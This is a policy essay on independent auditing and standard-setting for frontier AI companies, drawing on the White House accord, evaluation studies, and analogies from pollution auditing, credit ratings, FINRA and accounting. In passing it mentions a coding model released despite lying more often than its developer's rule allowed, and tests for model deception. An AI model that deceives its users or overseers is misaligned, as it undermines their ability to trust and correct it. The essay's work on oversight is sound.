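In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House and promised, among other things, to bring in outside auditors. With an outside audit, a company that writes its own standards would no longer be the only judge of its own work. How much of the problem this solves depends first on what the auditor checks.

### Three different checks

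Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. The company reports that its latest model scored 45% and releases it without the safeguards.

An auditor could check compliance, meaning whether the company ran the test before the release and followed its own rules on the result. She could check the company's claims, including whether a more skilled team could get a higher score from the model. Or she could check adequacy, meaning whether 60% is a sensible limit and whether the test has much to do with biological weapons.

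| Check | Question | Which of the five choices it takes from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the company do what its framework requires? | None completely, but the company is no longer sole judge of whether it kept its word, and can't quietly drop a practice |
| Claims | Are its statements about the model and safeguards true? | How to measure a danger and, if the auditor's result counts, who decides whether a model has met the threshold |
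| Adequacy | Does the framework protect the public well enough? | Potentially all five, if the company must act on the answer |

To judge whether a safety framework is adequate, auditors need a standard from outside it. They can set that standard themselves or use common industry practice, which would again leave the companies setting it.

Recent disputes show that what an audit catches depends on what it checks. A compliance check would probably have caught xAI's release of a coding model that lied more often than xAI's own rule allowed. It could also have tested OpenAI's reading of its rule on cyber safeguards before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But it would have found nothing wrong when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because Anthropic followed its own procedure for amendments. It might also have missed the danger that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the requirements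 in OpenAI's framework applied at release. A check on claims would have had a better chance of catching that danger, because OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do.

Under the reckless threshold described earlier, a model counts as dangerous only once it can make and release a biological weapon unaided. A scrupulous auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests, recorded the results honestly and found that the model fell short of that threshold, and she would be right to give it a clean report. The company could then tell customers that an independent auditor found it in full compliance with its safety standard, and few of them would ask how demanding the standard is. The auditor's good name would make a weak standard look stronger.

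Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had this problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed AI assessment system could likewise do more to protect companies than people.

Compliance audits can also make frameworks vaguer, for the same reason that fines can. Auditors could counter this by publishing a list of the clauses they found too vague to audit.

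The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has mostly treated outside assessment as a way to check claims. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes internal teams assessing a model's abilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders confirming or supplementing their work "where appropriate". The company therefore decides when an outside opinion is appropriate, which is odd if the purpose is to check the company.

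### What companies do when outsiders find a problem

Outsiders have tested frontier models for several years. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, records what happened after outside testers found problems.

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers classed 211 of them as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own public frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211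 adverse findings met them.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. The company had to have made a particular change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and documented it publicly with explicit attribution. A general statement that it takes safety seriously did not count. They found no qualifying response to 154 of the findings (86%).

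This doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of significant risks, because a company counts as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without linking it to the outside finding. Companies sometimes have decent reasons for silence, since a detailed account of how they blocked one jailbreak could help someone find the next. An evaluator may also have warned the company privately, so that it fixed the flaw before the report came out.

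Unpublished fixes would have to be very common for the picture to be reassuring, though. The study found a qualifying response to 25 of the 179 findings. To have dealt properly with 90% of all 179, companies would have to have handled another 136, or 88% of the apparent failures, without leaving the kind of public record that Casper and his co-authors were looking for. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

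The study used the companies' own frameworks to identify hazards, so the result is harder for companies to dismiss because they can't complain that their critics chose the dangers. For the same reason, the 211 adverse findings probably leave out harms the frameworks don't cover, such as addiction.

Governments did not do much with the findings either. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently.

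A public body doesn't necessarily need the power to order repairs for this to help. America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can only recommend changes. But when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing, with reasons for any refusal. A similar duty on AI developers would have settled much of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's figures, because developers would have had to answer each finding. A company could be required to confirm to a regulator that it had made a fix while keeping the technical details confidential.

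Some people who favour outside testing acknowledge its limits. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to correct the problems testers find.

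### When the company picks and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient with it. Economists have tested how much this matters and what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the company.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, some polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

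The researchers studied 473 factories and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

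Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the false reports came more from the terms of the job than from a shortage of honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also had two advantages that AI auditing lacks. The state had set a numerical limit and could punish factories that exceeded it, even by closing them. More truthful reports would have been much less useful if each factory had chosen its own limit.

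The effect found among small local auditors in Gujarat has also appeared among large credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, these agencies mainly charged investors for the ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

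Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities built from thousands of mortgages. A bank that disliked a preliminary rating could take its business to another agency. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also faulty computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Honest analysts with a bad model could have made many of the same mistakes, but because the banks were paying, the agencies had little reason to look for a model that would have lost them business.

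Some made-up numbers show how an AI evaluator might face the same pressure. It earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, at an average cost of $15 million. A false pass would cost the evaluator $100 million in lost reputation, but only if someone discovered it. If *d* is the chance of discovery, an evaluator that cares only about money does better by being honest when:

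*d* × $100 million > $15 million, so *d* > 15%

A dishonest report on an unreleased model may well be less likely to be discovered, since few outsiders can repeat the test. Regular re-checks would raise the chance of discovery. If a public body assigned the work and a harsh report had no effect on later assignments, the evaluator would lose nothing by being honest, and even a small chance of discovery would be enough to deter dishonesty. The Gujarat researchers used both re-checks and independent assignment.

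An AI company can withhold money from an evaluator, and it can also withhold access to its models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independent work, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that no such document can stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will give it access next time. An evaluator funded by donations rather than fees would have the same worry, since it can't study frontier models without access to them.

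Bak-Coleman also finds gaps that stricter wording could close. The AEF-1 check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He gives a hypothetical example of what he thinks the rules would allow. An evaluator is assessing a company his sister co-founded when it offers him a job at four times his salary.

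Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Many of its members consider AI a grave danger, so an evaluator with that background might be too quick to find a model unsafe. Random assignment and re-checks would help with this too, because they don't require anyone to know in advance which way an evaluator is biased.

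### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord of 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive their reports.

According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". This is a check of compliance with the company's own intentions. The quoted wording does not call for the auditor to judge whether the controls were worth having.

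Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already took some of the measures or had already promised them. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California, one of the experts quoted in the article, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical about putting so much faith in self-policing.

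On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 January 2027 each will also have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

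Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will use, which the company will write itself. Hiring the auditor early could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards easier to check, but it would then later assess rules it had helped shape.

Audit firms have criticised the accord for having no rules about auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another practitioner's commentary, argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so a rule requiring accreditation could bring it business, much as Stigler's theory would predict. The concern is still sound, because a company that wants a clean report cheaply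 has an incentive to hire the auditor who asks the fewest questions.

Accounting offers a precedent for fixing this without changing who pays. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the same client. It also required a new lead audit partner every five years, put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The AI accord includes a similar committee, but has no counterpart to the public inspectors or to the common accounting rules that every auditor uses to judge whether a company's books are correct.

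### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in September 2026, and OpenAI began a pilot in November. They address a weakness in earlier outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

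Most outside testers have also seen a model only through an external interface, shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such tests reveal little about a developer's internal systems, where the Hugging Face attack began. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026.

Anthropic's arrangements are the most developed. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess, and expertise in how tests can go wrong. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

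Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, question staff, verify that the company keeps its commitments and look for blind spots. This would check the company's compliance and its claims, and the search for blind spots comes close to checking whether its standards are adequate. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It has no obvious reason to favour a dangerous model, but it would probably be reluctant to tell its customers that a leading product was unsafe.

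Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) separates access from useful results, and events at OpenAI illustrate the difference. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Those staff already had inside access, so an embedded evaluator who noticed the same weakness would have achieved more only if she could have reported it to someone with the power to intervene.

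Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff could also adopt the company's views, which is how Kwak's cultural capture is supposed to work. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how many years each may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, though this would require more evaluators.

### Law and blueprints

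A company can end an evaluator's access under a voluntary arrangement, perhaps when that access matters most. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. California's legislators considered mandatory audits but dropped them, so a federal requirement would go further than the state's law.

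The duty to admit evaluators would give them access, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, paying it and filing away the report. The bill's value therefore depends heavily on how it deals with these problems. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor who arrives after an incident has to rely on people's memories, which may be self-serving. Karnofsky admits that thresholds create pressure to deny a model's abilities, and records would help here too, because an auditor could see how staff first classified a borderline result.

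The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, offers the most detailed blueprint for outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as verifying developers' claims and judging their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Its co-authors include Ball, who defends company expertise, and Casper, who led the Belfer Center study.

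One proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would help with a common confusion by letting readers tell whether "independently audited" meant a short audit or continuous verification.

The levels, however, describe how confident one can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the model is. A very thorough audit could confirm that a company had faithfully applied a reckless threshold. The "relevant standards" would have to rule that out, and somebody still has to write them. AVERI also cannot make a company accept an audit or act on one, so its plan depends on legislators, customers or insurers to demand that companies do so.

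The Gujarat reform gives a sense of how far the voluntary arrangements still have to go.

| | Gujarat reform | White House accord | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Repeated measurements on site | For each company and its auditor to arrange | Employee-like, but with no common standard |
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The company hires | Anthropic selects |
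| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | No central fund | No settled system |
| Publication | Reports go to the regulator | Reports go to a board committee | METR publishes its risk assessments |
| Power to compel a fix | The regulator can punish or close a factory | No outside enforcement announced | Anthropic remains responsible for safety decisions |

Anthropic does better than the accord on access and publication, and publication is probably more valuable. An accord auditor could give the board a damning report that no outsider reads. Companies can fairly object that publishing a full report might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving everything to the company and a body that oversees the verifiers, giving business customers what bears on their own use, and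 sharing anonymous, aggregate findings to help people develop better standards and methods. This seems workable, but anonymous findings wouldn't tell the public which developer had failed. Auditors could therefore also publish a short verdict on each company without the sensitive evidence.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Random assignment works only if there is a pool of auditors to draw from, and defenders of the present arrangements can argue that there hardly is one. Drawing out a frontier model's hidden abilities is less routine than measuring emissions from a chimney. METR made the first embedded assessment, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports and is now embedded there as well. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, which gives some idea of how much is missing. *This is how evaluators test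 if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about both the state of the science and the field's independence.

Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Many people who know how frontier models behave learned it at the companies, so a rule excluding everyone with a recent job, a consulting contract or a friend at a developer might leave very few. An expert with a declared conflict of interest may find more problems than an independent auditor who lacks that expertise.

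This is a good reason to wait for checks on companies' claims, but a weaker reason to wait for checks on their compliance. An auditor doesn't need to be an expert on pathogens to find out whether a company ran a promised test, when it did so and who approved the release. Cybersecurity auditors already examine such logs and approvals, and they could start now, while specialists develop the capacity to test the models.

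Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk wants the leading American AI companies and a few Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills and a commercial reason to find faults. But AI companies compete much harder than the nuclear operators who inspect each other's plants, so one might exaggerate a rival's failings, learn its secrets, or go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment. Rivals would be more useful for re-checking a specialist's results than for making the final judgment.

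The shortage doesn't justify letting companies choose and pay their auditors. If anything, it makes the arrangement riskier, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an evaluator that offends one could lose much of its work. New York already charges large developers part of the cost of supervision, and a similar levy could fund audits. A public body could then decide which team audits which company, even if it had only three teams. Under the accord, each of the six companies will instead hire its own auditor by 31 December.

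## Who else could write the standard

The outside standard that auditors need could come from a government-supervised industry body, an independent board whose rules a regulator enforces, private regulators that compete for customers, or a public authority. None of these would let a single company write rules for itself alone, but AI companies would still have some influence over all of them.

### An industry body under supervision

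In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, licenses them and punishes those who break the rules.

FINRA's members fund it through fees, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join. FINRA's staff draft new rules and its board approves them. The SEC then publishes each rule for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC.

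Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier", whatever country it came from. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Federal agencies would help where national security was at stake.

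The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the companies when developing them. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Companies would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved effective. After that, developers would need a frontier model to pass before releasing it in the United States.

This would eventually take more control away from companies than California's or New York's law does, since an outsider would run the tests and a failure would keep the model off the market. But Hassabis doesn't say how much dangerous ability should fail a model or who would decide that, nor who would judge whether the tests had proved effective, or by when. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules.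 Without one, a company that expected its model to fail could skip the tests, and the industry could argue every year that they weren't ready.

A review in the last month before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

The plan was popular with the people it would regulate. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes licensing, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. This may only mean that the plan is practical, but FINRA's record gives some reason to worry that it would also be too easy on the companies.

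Brad Bennett, who used to run enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" to warn off investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, although SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes and may be inclined to find fault.

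According to Kahn, the Trump administration considered putting the AI body under the SEC, because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. The SEC has supervised brokers since the 1930s and can usually tell when FINRA is too lenient with them. It has no experience with pathogens or cyberattacks, so it might approve whatever the AI body sent it.

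In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body of this kind could work but want its functions and funding divided. Two of them have been chief AI officials, one at the National Security Agency and the other at the federal standards institute. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before 2008. FINRA tries to address this conflict by having more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors' interests can shift over time, which critics call "composition drift".

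Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep AI companies' money from influencing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. Each company would commit money and model access together for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would use company expertise mainly for measurement. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would supply the neutral funding.

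### The same body without a supervisor

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has announced how it would enforce them.

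*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The body would also decide which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be covered in the first round but could come under the standards later. The working group had considered METR founder Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers but had not approached everyone on its list.

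Rivals have objected to the proposed standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea. Because both men compete with the three companies, they might have objected even to an excellent standard.

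Their complaint is still what Stigler's theory would predict. Suppose each assessment costs a developer $20 million. A company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a newcomer with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small firms. But the three founders would help decide where the frontier begins, and therefore when a growing rival has to start paying for assessments.

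An AI standards body without a supervisor would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. Brokers can't leave FINRA and keep working as brokers, but a developer could leave a voluntary AI body whenever its standards became expensive. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. Ball points out that AI developers risk breaking it if they share safety information directly with each other, and argues that they need a government or private intermediary. An agreement among three competitors to hold back a product seems even more likely to break it. FINRA has some protection from antitrust lawsuits, partly because the SEC approves its rules.

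The planned body would therefore begin with roughly the powers that the chemical industry's association had under Responsible Care.

### An independent board with a regulator behind it

In accounting, a private body that no company controls writes the standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), founded in 1973, decides how American companies must calculate their profits. A separate foundation appoints its members, who work full-time and must cut ties with previous employers.

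The board's staff research a problem and draft a standard, which the board publishes for comment. The members then vote on a final version. The SEC recognises the board's standards and requires listed companies to follow them, and outside auditors check the accounts. The SEC can punish a company that breaks the rules, and it can also overrule the board. Since 2002, listed companies have paid for the board through a compulsory fee, so a company that dislikes a draft can't withhold its money.

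An AI safety standard could define what counts as meaningful help with a biological weapon, set the score at which a company must add safeguards, and specify how to run the test. A regulator would make the standard binding. An auditor could then check every developer against the same text, so a company could not pass a careful audit by setting itself a reckless threshold.

The accounting board's worst defeat, over stock options, shows where such a design is weak. Stock options give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Under a rule from 1972, a company recorded the cost of an option as the share price on the day it granted the option, minus that fixed price. Most companies set the two prices equal, so the recorded cost was zero.

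Suppose a company grants its staff 10 million options when its shares trade at $20, and each option is worth about $8. The company has given them $80 million, or $20 million a year if they earn the options over four years. If its annual profit before counting the options was $50 million, an honest calculation would give $30 million before tax effects, but the old rule still gave $50 million.

In June 1993 the board proposed that companies record the estimated value of the options as a cost. Technology companies, which relied heavily on options, campaigned against the change, and the largest accounting firms, which had these companies as clients, also opposed it. They argued that nobody could value the options reliably because the standard formulas were designed for tradable options. They had a point, but recording no cost treated the options as worth nothing, which was almost certainly wrong.

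Companies defeated the Financial Accounting Standards Board's plan to make them count employee stock options as an expense by winning support in Congress, without having to persuade the board. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging the board to drop the plan. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every new accounting standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, urged the board to give way, which he later called his biggest mistake as chairman. The final standard, issued in 1995, recommended that companies count options as an expense but let them disclose the cost in a footnote instead.

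Nearly all companies chose to disclose the cost of stock options only in a footnote. At the start of 2002, only two companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, Boeing and the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie, counted options as an expense. Then Enron's collapse made investors suspicious of flattering accounts, and hundreds of companies began expensing options voluntarily. The board made the rule compulsory in December 2004, even though the House of Representatives had voted that summer to restrict it. The independent experts had been ready to adopt the rule in 1993, more than eleven years earlier.

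Secure funding since 2002 hasn't protected the board from political pressure. In March 2009 members of Congress threatened to act if it didn't relax its rules on valuing troubled mortgage assets, and it relaxed them within about three weeks. An AI standards board would face companies at least as able to lobby, and arguments about uncertain measurement that are considerably stronger than the ones about stock options.

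The board would also face the shortage of independent experts that limits auditing, and some candidates would have to give up very valuable company shares. But it would need perhaps seven members, and Barnes and Christiano are evidence that a few suitable people exist outside the companies' management.

### Regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark propose that private firms do much of the regulating. In their "regulatory markets", a government first decides what outcome it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles. The government then licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve that outcome, and every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators.

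The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks compliance and charges a fee. It can change its rules quickly when the technology changes, and it has a reason to find cheaper methods because its customers can switch to another regulator. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose results are inadequate. This design responds to the objection about democracy, since a public authority still decides how much risk people should bear.

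Ball's plan is similar but voluntary, and it leaves more decisions to private bodies. A government authorises several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer may ask one of them to certify that it meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, nobody can sue the developer for ordinary negligence when a customer misuses its model. The protection doesn't cover recklessness or deceit. The private body can withdraw a certificate, and the government can withdraw the body's authority if, for example, the body ignores violations.

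Either way, companies might shop for the mildest regulator. The invented company from earlier would lose $1 billion by delaying a model and $2 billion in a disaster. Now suppose that half of the $2 billion would come from lawsuits over customers' misuse, and that Ball's legal protection removes them. The company does better with a delay when:

*p* × $1 billion > $1 billion, so *p* > 100%

The company would never delay a release for financial reasons, so the public would depend entirely on the private body's standards. If the release had a 10% chance of being dangerous, a strict body that ordered a delay would cost the company $1 billion, while a lenient one that allowed the release would leave it with an expected loss of $100 million. Choosing the lenient body would save the company an expected $900 million, so that body could charge a much higher fee and still attract the company as a customer.

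American banking has shown how this can go wrong. Many lenders could choose between federal supervisors, which were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being accommodating. Less than a year later Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to be rescued by Bank of America. Two other large lenders under the same office, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008. Banks with other supervisors also failed, so the office was not solely to blame, but Congress voted to abolish it in 2010.

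Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, relies on the government to stop such a race by revoking licences. That should work tolerably well for self-driving cars, because a lax regulator's customers would soon have more accidents. It would work much less well for biological weapons. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year under a strict regulator and a 5% chance under a lax one, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 90% under the strict regulator and 60% under the lax one, so most likely neither will have had one. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead of their results, and would then need much of the expertise it was trying to buy.

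Requiring every private regulator to apply the same minimum threshold would limit the damage. They could still compete on price and testing methods, while a public body decided how dangerous a model may be. Congress hasn't yet settled on such an arrangement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would establish independent verification organisations and restrict some state laws for three years. If the verifiers set weak standards in that time, the states would be less able to correct them.

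### Rules from a public authority

Many campaigners would rather have the government write the standards. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding rules. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that Cantwell's plan also calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing.

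*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more specific design. Federal agencies responsible for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. They would publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check that the safeguards matched the risk.

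That would be very fast if the scale became a binding rule by the usual route. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency publishes a proposed rule and invites public comment. It must consider the comments, respond to serious objections and explain its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. To change the rule, the agency generally has to repeat the procedure. Taxpayers usually pay for the work, though some agencies charge the industries they regulate.

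*Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (Government Accountability Office, 2012) found that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than half that average time.

An open procedure doesn't guarantee equal influence either. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on federal rules. Businesses had submitted more than half of them, and agencies tended to change their rules towards what businesses wanted but not towards what other commenters wanted. Perhaps the businesses sent better evidence. Frontier AI companies surely would, since they would have run most of the tests. But their comments would be public, so a university or a rival could answer them,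 whereas nobody can do that when a company revises its framework in private.

Speed matters more for some parts of a standard than for others. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. The goal isn't binding, but it has lasted four decades while engineers repeatedly changed how they calculated the risk. An AI agency could use the slow procedure to decide which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable, and publish the tests as guidance that it revises every few months. Ball's warning that a safety standard could be out of date within a season applies mainly to the tests.

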